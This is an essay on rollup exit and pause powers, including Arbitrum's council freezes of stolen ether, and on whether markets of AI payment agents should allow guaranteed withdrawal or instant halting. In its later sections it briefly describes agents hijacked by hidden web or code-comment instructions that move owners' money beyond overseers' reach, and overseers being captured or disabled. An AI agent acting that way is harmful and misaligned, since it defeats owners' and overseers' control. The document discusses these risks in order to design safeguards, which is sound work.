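A user of an OP Stack chain may have to wait six months to withdraw her money, but she can still protect it during the pause. If the sequencer does not include her transactions, she can force one through within 12 hours, for example to repay a loan or sell a token that is losing value. On Scroll, the pause also disabled the function that accepts forced transactions, so a borrower facing an uncooperative sequencer could neither withdraw nor repay.

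Scroll's council could end a malicious pause by revoking the role of whoever imposed it, which satisfied the older Stage 1 rules. But revoking the role needed a majority, so a bribed minority could prevent it. Scroll has since replaced its council with a team wallet, so users can no longer appeal to an outside committee.

Scroll's sequencer could ignore forced transactions for seven days before enforced batch mode opened, and L2BEAT argues that the rules should also treat this period as a pause.

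L2BEAT's stages cover only the powers of the people who run a rollup, but token issuers can also block withdrawals of their own tokens. The dYdX trading rollup qualified for Stage 1 because its operators could not block withdrawals, but the only asset it supported was USDC, a dollar token whose issuer, Circle, can freeze any holder's balance. Circle could therefore have stopped any dYdX user from withdrawing. L2BEAT reasons that people who choose such a token have already accepted this risk.

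### The ether that Arbitrum's council moved

On 18 April 2026 attackers exploited the bridge of KelpDAO, a service that stakes users' ether and gives them a tradable receipt called rsETH. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that the bridge relied on a single verifier, so one false confirmation was enough to release 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. The attackers used the rsETH as collateral to borrow about $236 million of ether from Aave and other lending protocols. They moved some of the proceeds to Arbitrum One, including 30,766 ether worth about $71 million.

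Arbitrum's Security Council, which can act when nine of its twelve members sign, seized that ether. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes three steps, which the council combined in one Ethereum transaction:

1. It upgraded the inbox, the Ethereum contract that also receives forced transactions, and added a function that could send a message in the name of any address.
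2. It used that function to send a transfer from the attacker's address to a holding address on Arbitrum One.
3. It restored the inbox's original code.

The council did not need the attacker's private key. All three steps ran in a single transaction, so nobody else could use the new function in between. Arbitrum's nodes then carried out the transfer because they have to process what the inbox sends them. This rule protects censored users, but it also let the council move someone's money without their consent.

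The council's post dates the action to 11:26 pm Eastern time on 21 April. This must be wrong, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) was published at 12:26 am that day. DailyCoin's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives 11:26 pm on 20 April, which was already 21 April in UTC.

Token holders could not have acted in time. According to a proposal listed on Goverland, Arbitrum's ordinary process for such a change takes about 49 days: two weeks of discussion and informal voting, a three-day wait before the binding vote, 14 days of voting, and 18 days of waiting periods afterwards. The council acted without giving users the 18 days' notice they get of an ordinary change.

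*Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. Supporters of the freeze pointed out that the money was on its way to North Korean hackers, that the council had not touched anyone else's funds, and that it could not spend the frozen money without a token-holder vote. Haseeb Qureshi, whose history of Plasma appears in the previous section, said that "decentralization is not a suicide pact". Michael Egorov, founder of the exchange Curve, replied that a chain whose council can freeze anyone's funds is not neutral infrastructure. The lawyer Gabriel Shapiro objected that freezes undermine the purpose of finance without middlemen, and that the next target could be a dissident or anyone named in a subpoena.

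The supporters are right about how the council used its power, but the power is much broader than that use. On Arbitrum's forum, Robby Greenfield called the recovery clean but asked what would stop the council from adding the same function again for another purpose. Other participants asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze and which conditions justify one. Travers Smith reports that the council acted with input from law enforcement and warns that a tracing mistake could lead a council to take an innocent person's money.

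Russo proposed fixing the rules in advance. A council could act only on objective triggers, such as published evidence linking funds to a sanctioned group, and its action would reverse automatically unless token holders approved it within a set time. Reversal is practical if a freeze leaves the money in a holding address, but much harder if a halt has already cost borrowers their collateral. Russo would also let some rollups keep active councils and others do without, so that users could choose.

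### Who gets the money

The council's post left the release of the ether to token holders. Their first vote, to give it to a joint fund for KelpDAO's victims, passed with 90.96 percent in favour, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). By then a court had become involved. On 1 May, people holding unpaid US judgments against North Korea had served a notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the body of token holders, forbidding it to move the ether. Their lawyer served it in a post on Arbitrum's forum (Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*). The creditors' argument depends on the ether being North Korea's property. A reply in the same discussion, *[Constitutional] AIP*, countered that a thief never acquires ownership, so the ether still belonged to the depositors.

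Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) describes the compromise that followed. Aave's US company filed an emergency motion on 4 May, and on 8 May the court allowed token holders to vote on sending the ether to a wallet that the company controls. The restriction would still apply to the ether there, and the court would decide later whether it could go to the victims. L2BEAT's governance team, which votes on Arbitrum proposals, supported the transfer and argued in the thread for *[Constitutional] AIP* that the court had not forced token holders to approve it. Another delegate asked for a standing policy on assets that the council freezes.

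The victims did not have to wait for the court. Protos' *Aave TVL still down 43% since KelpDAO hack* reports that other companies rebuilt the missing collateral and that Aave declared all its markets normal by late May. Before then, some Aave depositors could not withdraw, even though nobody had paused their withdrawals. More than $8 billion left Aave within two days of the theft, and borrowers had borrowed everything that remained in its pools of dollar tokens.

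The council used the same power again on 30 October 2026. The day before, hackers had taken about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, according to VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority*. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that the council moved 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token, to a holding address at 00:08 UTC. Binance asked for the assets back on 5 November. Returning them would require another temporary upgrade to the inbox. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports 160.6 million votes in favour, above the 150 million required, before voting closed on 4 December.

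A court could again delay the transfer. An Abu Dhabi injunction of 18 November named the Arbitrum Foundation among those holding frozen assets. Binance offered to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the foundation, the council's members and Offchain Labs, with no cap and no expiry date. The more often a council shows that it can move money, the more reason litigants have to ask a court to make it do so, and they would have no reason to ask if the council lacked that power.

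### A repair inside the seven-day wait

The council also uses its powers for repairs. A second post, Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes a flaw in the timelock on Ethereum that carries out token holders' decisions. Arbitrum's bridge needs the proposer role in the timelock to deliver those decisions. The timelock had inherited a function that lets any account give up its own role, and the function checked only that the call came from the bridge, not who on Arbitrum One had sent the message. Anyone could therefore have sent a message that made the bridge give up its role, which would have left token holders unable to upgrade the system.

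The foundation told the council at 00:24 British time on 22 May, and the council's fix took effect about 66 hours later, at 18:50 on 24 May. A malicious message, like any withdrawal, would have had to wait seven days, so the council would have had time to stop it even if someone had sent it just before the warning. The foundation says no funds were ever at risk, and the council could have restored the role afterwards.

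The wait that delays honest users gave the council time to respond without pausing anyone. A one-day wait would have been too short, because the council took 66 hours. But the urgency was low, and the council might have moved faster if depositors' money had been in danger.

The fix added one check to the bridge to reject a single message with the exact harmful content, and nodes needed no update. But withdrawals also pass through that part of the bridge, so nine signers could use the same kind of check to block a particular person's withdrawal.

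### Minutes for the attacker, days for the committee

Most attackers do not have to wait seven days. Travers Smith reports that Drift's attackers took about $285 million in 31 withdrawals over twelve minutes. A committee whose members have to wake up, talk and sign cannot respond that quickly.

| Case | How fast the attack ran | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKSwap, July 2025 | 13 minutes from the attacker's contract to the first withdrawal | None in time | About $5 million lost |
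| Drift, April 2026 | 12 minutes | None in time | About $285 million lost |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | Stolen on 18 April, with some proceeds still on Arbitrum One days later | Council froze them more than two days after the theft | About a quarter of the value frozen |
| Arbitrum's timelock flaw, May 2026 | An attack would have taken 7 days | Council repaired it in 66 hours | No loss |
| Binance, October 2026 | Stolen on 29 October | Council froze what was on Arbitrum One by 00:08 UTC the next day | A small part of the theft frozen |

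Five cases are too few to estimate how often a pause arrives in time, and successful pauses may attract less attention than large thefts. In these cases, the council acted in time only where something had already slowed the money down, either because the thieves had left ether in an account on Arbitrum One or because the message would have had to wait in a queue. The freezes also recovered money after the thefts rather than preventing them. In the Binance case, the frozen ether was worth about $14 million at late November's price. Circle-linked wallets that VOA lists as frozen held about $825 million, or 13 percent of the total.

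In November 2025, an attacker exploited rounding errors in some older designs of Balancer, an exchange that uses pools of tokens, and took more than $100 million. Balancer had given its pools a pause function that expired after a set period, so that users would not depend indefinitely on the people who controlled it. The function had expired for some of the pools under attack, so nobody could pause them. It was still active for newer pools with the same flaw, and Balancer could stop trading in them.

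Developers who set an expiry date on the power to pause a contract assume that a contract which has survived for long enough has no serious bugs left. Compound's and MakerDAO's developers made similar judgements about when a delay was safe. Balancer's bug was still there after the power to pause had expired. An earlier expiry gives users more certainty that they can exit but exposes them to more risk from bugs.

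Balancer could stop the attack and still let users leave because its pools have a recovery mode, which works while trading is paused. A provider hands back her shares and receives the same fraction of every token in the pool, so a provider with 2 percent of the shares gets 2 percent of whatever the attacker has left. Because payouts are proportional, nobody gains by leaving first. Recovery mode skips the pricing calculations, where a bug is most likely to be, but it relies on a correct record of who owns the shares. If an attacker has created false shares, recovery mode would pay out on those too.

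A rollup's bridge cannot easily do the same. A pool can calculate each provider's share from its own records, but the bridge relies on a state root to determine what each user is owed. If the root may be false, paying users according to it could send funds to the thief.

### Letting money out slowly

A withdrawal limit slows an attacker automatically, before anyone has noticed the attack. The usual design works like a tank that refills at a steady rate. Withdrawals drain the tank, and when it is empty users wait for it to refill. If the tank holds B dollars, refills at r dollars a day, and someone stops the bridge after t days, an attacker can take at most

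B + r × t

A tight limit also traps honest users in a mass exit. For a bridge with a reserve of R dollars, everyone can leave within W days only if

r ≥ (R − B) ÷ W

The two formulas together give the cost of keeping the exit usable. Take a bridge with $300 million and a tank of $10 million:

| Everyone can leave within | Refill per day | Most a thief gets if the bridge stops after 1 hour | After 66 hours |
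|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | $41.4 million | $11.7 million | $123.9 million |
| 30 days | $9.7 million | $10.4 million | $36.6 million |
| No limit | None needed | $300 million | $300 million |

If an alarm stops the bridge within an hour, the length of the exit hardly affects the loss. If the response takes as long as the council's did in May 2026, a bridge with a 30-day exit loses less than a third as much as one with a seven-day exit. The stricter design described in the first section, which refilled at $1 million a day, would let the thief take much less but would keep some users of this bridge waiting for most of a year.

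Someone with enough money could block everyone else from leaving by repeatedly withdrawing and redepositing until the daily allowance ran out. Letting deposits restore the allowance prevents this, because each redeposit restores what the withdrawal used. A thief can't use this rule to increase the bridge's losses, because each extra dollar withdrawn requires depositing a dollar first.

The limit also has to be protected from attackers. Drift had withdrawal limits, but Travers Smith notes that the attackers removed them once they had administrative control. Raising a limit should therefore go through a timelock, while lowering one can take effect sooner, as with the asymmetric delays in Morpho's vaults. Lowering a limit to zero pauses withdrawals, so the rules on expiry and cooldown need to cover that too. Otherwise, a council that can lower limits at any time could close the exit without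 using the pause function.

### When a council should overrule the proof system

A council that can overrule the proof system protects users from its bugs but exposes them to the council's own failures. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, calculates which risk is larger. He assumes that each member has a 10 percent chance of "breaking", which means both signing what she should refuse and refusing what she should sign. He also assumes that members break independently. The chance that at least k of n members break is then

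P(n, k) = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members out of n. If p is the chance that the proof system fails, the chance that the rollup fails depends on its stage:

- At Stage 0, four of seven members can overrule the proofs at any time, so the quality of the proofs does not matter. The chance of failure is P(7, 4) = 0.0027, or 0.27 percent.
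- At Stage 1, six of eight members can overrule the proofs. The rollup fails if the proofs fail and at least three members are broken, because the remaining five are too few to correct the result. It also fails if six members are broken and force a false result themselves. The chance is p × P(8, 3) + P(8, 6), or 0.0381 × p + 0.000023.
- At Stage 2, in this simplified version, the council has no say and the chance is p.

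| Chance that the proof system fails | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27% | 0.38% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.27% | 0.040% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.006% | 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 0.27% | 0.002% | 0.001% |

Setting the formulas equal shows that Stage 1 is safest when the proofs' chance of failing is between about 0.0024 percent (one in 41,000) and 7.1 percent. Stage 0 is safest above that range, and Stage 2 is safest below it.

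The second threshold depends heavily on the assumption that council members fail independently. Buterin acknowledges that they could collude, or that one attack or one government could reach them all. If there is a 0.1 percent chance of a single event that breaks the whole council, Stage 1 fails at least 0.1 percent of the time however good the proofs are. Stage 2 then becomes safer once the chance of a proof failure drops below about 0.11 percent, or one in 940. That threshold is more than 40 times higher than the one that assumes independence, so the case for removing the council is easier to meet. Stage 1 lowers the risk of a shared failure by requiring enough council members from outside the main organisation to block a decision. However, these outsiders may still use the same signing software or live under the same government.

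Changes needed signatures from two of the five members of Drift's council. If members break independently, the chance that at least two do is 8.1 percent, about 30 times Buterin's figure for Stage 0. The real risk was probably higher, because the attackers approached Drift's contributors as a group, posing as a trading firm and meeting them at conferences.

The model counts failures regardless of their severity, and it assumes that a council member is as likely to lose her key as to steal. The 10 percent figure is an assumption with no stated time period, so the model can't predict how often a rollup will fail in a year. Nobody has measured p either. Buterin wants sites like L2BEAT to publish measures of a proof system's maturity alongside the rollup's stage, and he warns against hurrying to Stage 2 at the expense of work on the proofs. He also notes that a rollup can combine several independent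 proof systems, which lowers p and leaves the council to break ties when the systems disagree.

Buterin concludes that Stage 0 is hardly ever justified. One objection is that six of eight members may be too slow to sign when someone finds a critical bug. He again answers that any single member could delay withdrawals, here by one or two weeks.

Under his own assumptions, each member has a 10 percent chance of breaking, so the chance that at least one of eight breaks is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. If any one member can start a delay, that power is likely to be held eventually by a broken member who might misuse it, so it would need the same expiry and cooldown as a company's pause. Requiring three of eight signatures cuts the chance that broken members could start a wrongful delay to 3.8 percent, and the model gives only a 0.002 percent chance of having too few honest members to start a justified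 one. But three people take longer to reach than one, and Drift's attackers needed only twelve minutes.

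## Guaranteed exit compared with instant pausing in markets of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a multi-step task without a person directing each step. Some agents now hold money and spend it on data, computing time or the work of other agents. If a market of these agents goes wrong, its operator could halt them all at once, or its contracts could let each owner withdraw her money without the operator's help. Bridge designers face the same choice, but agents trade much faster than people and can watch a contract day and night.

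### What agents pay for today

The easiest agent payments to measure are those made through x402, because they appear on public blockchains. According to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which summarises research with the data company Artemis, Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed x402, and it launched in May 2025. A payment has four steps:

1. An agent asks a web server for something, such as a price or a file.
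2. The server replies with the web's old status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats the request.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays these payments, checks the authorisation, sends it to the blockchain and pays the gas.

The payments settle mainly on Base, Solana and Polygon. Google, OpenAI and Stripe back other systems, which are newer or harder to observe. One of them, the Machine Payments Protocol from Stripe and Tempo, settled about $25,000 in its first few weeks in spring 2026.

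A large number of x402 payments doesn't by itself show real demand, because facilitators pay the gas and anyone can pay themselves a million times for almost nothing. *Coinbase’s x402 Records 138.5M Transactions* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports a count by the analysis company Chainalysis, which covers only Base up to the end of September. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the gas for all 136.7 million payments in its sample cost about $356,000. It also traced the money and found that in 21 percent of the payments it went back to the payer or around a closed group of wallets. In another 64 percent, the money moved between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because they shared a source of funds. Some of those payments may be a wallet company's internal bookkeeping, but they don't show that independent customers exist.

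Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis from the blockchain tracing company TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts. He removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He attributed 7.5 percent of that to agents under a loose test and 0.6 percent under a strict one.

| Count | Payments | Total value | Value that may reflect real demand |
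|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues: Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | $0.19 million to $20.3 million |
| Hodge: Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | $0.15 million to $1.9 million from agents |
| Visa: to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | Total already excludes known wash and test activity |

Hodge puts agents' current spending at $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which is close to what the strict test implies. Such estimates depend heavily on the test used. For example, the data vendor Bitquery describes a wallet that bought from one seller three times a second for 52 days. It made about 13.5 million purchases at about 0.7 cents each, worth $94,000 in total. Bitquery calls the wallet an agent, but Hodge's tests would exclude it because it pays one seller a fixed price.

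So far the amounts at risk are small. If that wallet malfunctioned and its owner took ten minutes to stop it, it would waste about $12.60. The monthly value of x402 payments also fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026, according to CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back*.

### Who can stop an agent's payments

Several companies can already stop an agent that pays through x402 on Base:

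| Who | What they can stop | What the owner can do without them |
|---|---|---|
| A facilitator | Relaying the agent's payments | Use another facilitator, or pay the gas and send the transfer directly |
| A wallet company that holds the agent's keys | Everything the agent does with that wallet | Nothing |
| Circle, which issues USDC | Transfers from any USDC balance | Nothing, unless she swapped the USDC for something else in time |
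| Base's operator | Any transaction on Base | Force a transaction through Ethereum within 12 hours |
| Whoever can pause Base's bridge | Withdrawals to Ethereum | Keep using the money on Base |

A facilitator cannot take an agent's money, because it only relays transfers that the agent has signed. But a dominant facilitator can affect the whole market, and Ling and colleagues found one on each of the two chains they studied. When the largest one on Base began charging per payment on 1 January 2026, the daily number of payments began its largest sustained fall. Several groups of wallets that had been paying themselves also shut down within days, so the fee may not be the whole cause.

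Circle's power extends much further, because 99.6 percent of the value in Hodge's count moved in USDC. Circle issues USDC directly on Base, so Base's bridge has none to release in exchange for it. To leave without Circle's cooperation, an owner has to swap her USDC for ether on Base and withdraw the ether. Someone also has to pay for the forced transaction on Ethereum. Agents whose facilitators always pay the gas may have no ether, and a small agent may hold less than the full forced route costs, which is about 50 cents at 1 gwei. Solana is itself a Layer 1, so owners there have no underlying chain through which to leave.

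None of these companies reviews a payment before it happens. Hodge points out that x402 has no place for a confirmation step, a hold or a review queue, because the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it. The companies can stop an agent from making another payment, but they may be too late to recover the most recent one.

### The safeguards researchers propose

The most detailed proposals for markets of AI agents are in *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind. The paper describes a "sandbox economy", a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. It classifies such markets by their permeability, or how easily trouble passes between them and the human economy. Its warning example is the flash crash of 2010, in which automated trading programs are thought to have caused a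 sudden collapse in share prices. If a permeable market of agents crashed in the same way, ordinary people could lose money.

They propose three layers of oversight. Automated overseers watch the market in real time, enforce basic rules and flag anomalies. A second automated system can put temporary holds on accounts or transactions while it collects evidence. Human experts review only the hardest cases. They also suggest giving agents their own currency, with humans overseeing its exchange for ordinary money, so that a crash is less likely to spread.

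Guaranteed exit conflicts with using a boundary to contain problems in a market of AI agents. Any route that lets owners withdraw without permission also lets problems spread outside the market. If a human must approve each exchange of the agents' currency for dollars, owners can leave only with that person's consent. A designer therefore has to choose how much of the boundary to give up.

In a later paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), the group argues that a network of specialised agents could become generally intelligent before any single system does. Several of its safeguards would stop agents or hold their money:

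- Circuit breakers would respond to signs of trouble such as a sudden jump in transactions. They would start with higher fees or rate limits for particular agents and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. The market would resume once overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.
- Agents would deposit a bond before taking on risky work. They would lose it if an independent AI overseer found that they had acted maliciously or negligently.
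- Authorised overseers could stop any agent, along with every task it had delegated to others, and resume the work if the stop proved unwarranted.

More recent work focuses on identifying agents and measuring risk. Hodge recommends accurate registration, reputations that agents can check for themselves, and monitoring of the number of payments as well as their size. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) searched about 120 million transactions on Base and Solana for patterns consistent with risks specific to x402, but did not label any as confirmed attacks.

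None of these works proposes a right to withdraw that operators cannot block. Nobody appears to have tested guaranteed exit against instant pausing in a live or simulated market of agents, so any comparison has to rely on what has happened to rollups and lending protocols, and on arithmetic.

### Exit and pausing, failure by failure

| Failure | Guaranteed exit | Instant pause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful change, announced | Owners can leave first if the notice is longer than the exit | Helps only if someone independent can block the change |
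| Harmful change, unannounced | Too late | Too late, unless an outsider stops the contract before the money moves |
| Operator halts the market | Gets money out after hours or days | No use, because everything has already stopped |
| Operator refuses one agent | Gets the money out, but too slowly to save a trade | No use |
| Thief exploits the code | The thief can leave too | Limits the loss if it comes within minutes |
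| Runaway trading | Helps owners who notice, after a delay | Stops the losses for everyone |
| Mistaken or hostile pause | Owners can leave anyway if the pause does not cover withdrawals | The pause is the problem |

Exit does better in four of the seven cases and pausing in two, but the cases aren't equally common or costly. On rollups, operator stoppages have been frequent and usually cheap, while thefts have been rarer and very expensive. No comparable record exists for runaway trading by AI agents. Unlike an exploit, such trading doesn't require anyone to break a rule, because agents that all follow their instructions may still collectively lose money or push a price to an absurd level.

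### Illustration: a $10 million market

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 owners put $10 million into a pool that their agents use for trading. The agents start making bad trades with outsiders, and the pool loses 1 percent of its remaining value every minute. After t minutes it holds

$10 million × 0.99ᵗ

| Response | Minutes until the losses stop | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|
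| Automatic halt | 1 | $9.90 million |
| Pause after 10 minutes | 10 | $9.04 million |
| Pause after an hour | 60 | $5.47 million |
| Exit by the OP Stack's forced route | 720 | $7,200 |
| Exit after 24 hours | 1,440 | $5 |

The pause after ten minutes saves 90 percent of the money, while the exit after 24 hours saves nothing. Even the slow pause saves far more than either exit.

However, the last two rows assume that the money stays in the pool until the exit is complete. If the sequencer is working, an owner can take her share out of the pool and start a withdrawal within seconds. She then waits days for the bridge to pay, but the amount is fixed. If her software notices the losses after ten minutes, she loses the same 9.6 percent as under the pause. Unlike a pause, her withdrawal doesn't protect the other 999 owners. If the operator refuses her request, she is back to waiting 12 or 24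 hours.

Now suppose the pool is healthy, but its operator announces new code that will take effect in seven days and let it take everything. Leaving takes 24 hours, so owners have six days to decide. If the owners of 95 percent of the money leave, the operator takes the remaining $500,000. To limit the loss to the $956,000 lost under the ten-minute pause, the owners of at least 90.4 percent have to leave. Many dYdX users stayed after a warning, so too few owners may leave, but agents that watch the contract might be more likely to do so.

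If the new code also controls the bridge, owners have to finish withdrawing their money through the bridge before the change takes effect. With Base's five-day challenge period, they have 7 − 1 − 5 = 1 day to decide, and with a seven-day challenge period they have none.

A pause helps these owners only if someone independent of the operator can use it to block the change. An operator that controls the pause can close withdrawals on the first day, wait out the week and take all $10 million.

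Which arrangement loses less depends on how likely each event is. Let r be the chance of a runaway in a given year, and a the chance that whoever holds the switch uses it to trap the owners and take the pool. Suppose that without a switch, a runaway costs everything, but every owner escapes a hostile change. The expected loss, as a share of the pool, is then

with a switch: 0.096 × r + a

without a switch: r

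The switch is worth having if a is less than about 0.9 × r, so the owners would be better off without it only if the operator were almost as likely to steal the pool as the agents are to run away. That is a strong argument for a pause, but it relies on two unknown probabilities. The example also overstates the harm of many runaways, because owners would have plenty of time to exit a market that lost 1 percent a day.

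### Nobody has to hold the switch

The main argument for guaranteed exit is that owners do not have to trust whoever can stop the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people or the agents themselves could capture the safety enforcement system they propose, then disable it or use it as a weapon. A switch that halts every agent would be an obvious target.

Even with an exit, owners still have to trust Ethereum, the bridge's code and, for USDC, Circle. Anyone who has stolen from the pool can also use the exit, as on a rollup.

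A faulty agent can also use a guaranteed exit. If an attacker hides text on a web page that tricks an agent into sending its owner's money elsewhere, an exit that the agent controls lets the attacker move the money beyond the reach of any overseer. A market that relies on bonds also has to exclude them from the exit, because an agent that could withdraw its bond at any time would do so as soon as it expected a penalty.

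Speed matters most for these objections. The wallet in Bitquery's example could make about 130,000 purchases during the OP Stack's 12-hour forced-inclusion window. Exits may be fast enough to protect an owner from an operator who must give a week's notice, but they are too slow to protect her from another agent.

### Software can read every queued change

Advance notice of a code change is worth little to a person with $100 who does not read calldata. An agent can check a timelock every few seconds, compare the new code with the old and withdraw before the change takes effect. Serving one more owner costs very little, so a seven-day delay might give small owners protection that only large funds have now.

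An agent can read a change and still misunderstand it, though. Compound's Proposal 62 was public for eight days, and its reviewers missed the bug. An AI model might or might not have caught it. A hostile operator could also write code to mislead the agents that review it, for example by hiding instructions in the comments. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents can follow malicious text in shared documents as if it were trustworthy.

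Many important changes also never pass through a timelock, such as changes to the facilitator's fee on Base, the filter in a sequencer or the prices on a seller's website. Some safety rules may have to be secret. Tomašev and colleagues recommend hiding the conditions that trigger a circuit breaker, because agents would otherwise learn to stay just below the limit. A market could still publish who can pause it, what the pause covers and how long it lasts, and keep only the trigger values private.

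Agents that read the same change might also all react to it in the same way. Suppose each of the 1,000 owners has an agent that mistakes a harmless upgrade for a hostile one 1 percent of the time. If the mistakes are independent, about ten owners leave after each upgrade and the market hardly notices. If every agent uses the same model and makes the same mistakes, nobody leaves after 99 upgrades out of 100, and everyone leaves after the other one. With an upgrade every two weeks, the chance of at least one such run in a year is

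1 − 0.99²⁶ = 23 percent

The average number of unnecessary exits is the same in both cases, but a lending pool could survive the first and might not survive the second. The similarity between copies of one model makes a run more likely, though Tomašev and colleagues regard such copies as an advantage because they are less likely to work against one another.

There is no recorded case of AI agents that share a model rushing to withdraw together. Ling and colleagues report that in November 2025, three wallets that were paying themselves through x402 stopped within two seconds of each other. Whoever ran them probably switched them off, so this shows only how quickly automated wallets can stop together. A shared model could also weaken pausing, because an automated overseer that uses the same model as the agents could make the same mistake about when to halt.

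### The threat of leaving

An operator who knows that customers can leave has a reason to treat them well. The fall in x402 payments after the facilitator's new fee fits this, but the payers who stopped were mostly moving money among their own wallets. Their response shows that people with no real need for a service react to its price, and customers who needed the market might have stayed.

The threat of leaving works only if owners have somewhere else to go. If one facilitator or marketplace dominates, an owner can withdraw her money but may find no other market to use it in. The threat also won't deter an operator who plans to take the whole pool, because departures cost the operator only future income. In that case, the exit itself protects owners.

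Leaving a market also does nothing for people outside it. If agents crash the price of something that pension funds own, or fill a shared database with useless text (an example from Tomašev and colleagues), the pension savers and the database's other users have nothing to withdraw. The owners who leave are also likely to be those who object to what the agents are doing, so the remaining owners may be less careful as a group. Tomašev and colleagues would charge agents for such damage and halt them if it became serious, and a guaranteed exit cannot replace either measure.

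### Jobs and debts that cannot leave

Agents that hire one another create obligations that a withdrawal can break. Suppose agent A hires agent B for a job worth $100, and B hires C for $40 and D for $30. A's owner withdraws everything before the job is finished. B now owes $70 and has no income to pay it. If B's owner also withdraws everything, C and D lose their pay, even though neither dealt with A.

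Visa notes that when money moves through chains of agents, there is no settled way to reverse a payment that went wrong. It is also unclear who is responsible for an agent's mistake: its owner, the seller, the model's developer or the company that hosts the agent.

One solution is to lock the money for a job in a contract when the job starts. The amount an owner can withdraw is then

her balance − payments locked for unfinished jobs − bonds − debts

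This limits the right to leave, but owners agree to each limit when they take on a job. The contracts also need deadlines, because otherwise an operator or a hostile customer could trap money by leaving jobs permanently unfinished. C and D would be paid from the locked $70 if they delivered their work, and A's owner would get the rest of her $100 back if B missed the deadline.

Most x402 payments avoid the problem because the buyer pays for each request separately. An agent that buys one price quote at a time has almost nothing outstanding when it leaves. Long projects that involve many agents would be much harder to exit, and Tomašev and colleagues expect these projects to be the most powerful.

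### Should the agent or its owner hold the right?

Either the agent or the person it acts for can hold the right to exit, and the choice affects whether anyone can stop a faulty agent.

If the agent holds the key and can send money anywhere, it can respond to a hostile change at 3 am without waking its owner. But the owner then cannot reliably stop it, because an agent that is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control could move the money to a new wallet before she shuts it down. The overseers whom Tomašev and colleagues want would have the same problem.

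If only the owner holds the right to withdraw, she can revoke the agent's access and keep her money. But she has to notice the problem herself, so she loses the advantage of having software read every queued change. CryptoSlate reports that approval steps in wallets still block many small automatic payments, so some owners already accept having to step in themselves, and would presumably accept it for withdrawals too.

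A compromise would let the agent start a withdrawal but only to an address that its owner set in advance:

| Who can withdraw, and where | Speed | What a faulty or hijacked agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, to any address | Seconds | Take everything |
| The owner only | As fast as she notices | Nothing through the exit |
| The agent, to the owner's fixed address | Seconds | Leave when it should not, which costs fees and missed trades |

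Only the owner should be able to change the fixed address, and only after a delay, since otherwise a thief with her key could redirect the money at once. The compromise also does not cover money that the agent has already paid to others. If the agent has hired ten more agents and given each a budget, the owner needs a way to reach those budgets too. Tomašev and colleagues address the equivalent problem for halts by requiring a record of every delegated task.

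The right to exit may belong to neither the agent nor its owner. Ling and colleagues describe platforms that keep the keys for their customers' agents and fund them all from a single account. Such a platform can leave the market whenever it likes, while the customer has only a claim on the platform. Markets also can't reliably identify an agent's owner. People can declare in public registries that an agent is theirs, but Hodge reports that these declarations are voluntary and unverified, and that most participants don't make them. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent to have a verified legal owner before it enters a market. That would establish whose address should receive the money, but it would also let whoever controls the registry keep people out.

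### Halting trades but leaving withdrawals open

Designers can combine instant pausing with guaranteed exit by letting the switch halt new trades and payments while withdrawals stay open, as Balancer's recovery mode does. The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* would pause only non-essential activity, so withdrawals could continue if the market's rules counted them as essential.

In the $10 million example, a trading halt after ten minutes leaves $9.04 million for the owners to withdraw. A hostile operator could use the halt to stop the owners from trading but not from withdrawing, so a in the formula above becomes very small. The pool should also pay proportional shares, as Balancer does, so that a run does no extra damage. Owners could still receive assets they can't immediately sell, and those in the middle of a trade could lose money while prices move elsewhere.

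Under this design, a halt stops further thefts, but someone who has already exploited the pool's code to get a balance of, say, $956,000 can withdraw along with everyone else. To catch the thief, a market has to delay at least some withdrawals.

### Pauses that expire

A short automatic pause could also cover withdrawals if it ends by itself. With a one-hour pause and a 23-hour cooldown, a hostile party could close the exit for at most one hour in every 24, or about 4 percent of the time. An hour is a long time for agents, but people would need much longer to find and repair a fault. If runaway agents resumed trading after the pause, they would lose practically everything before the next pause was allowed.

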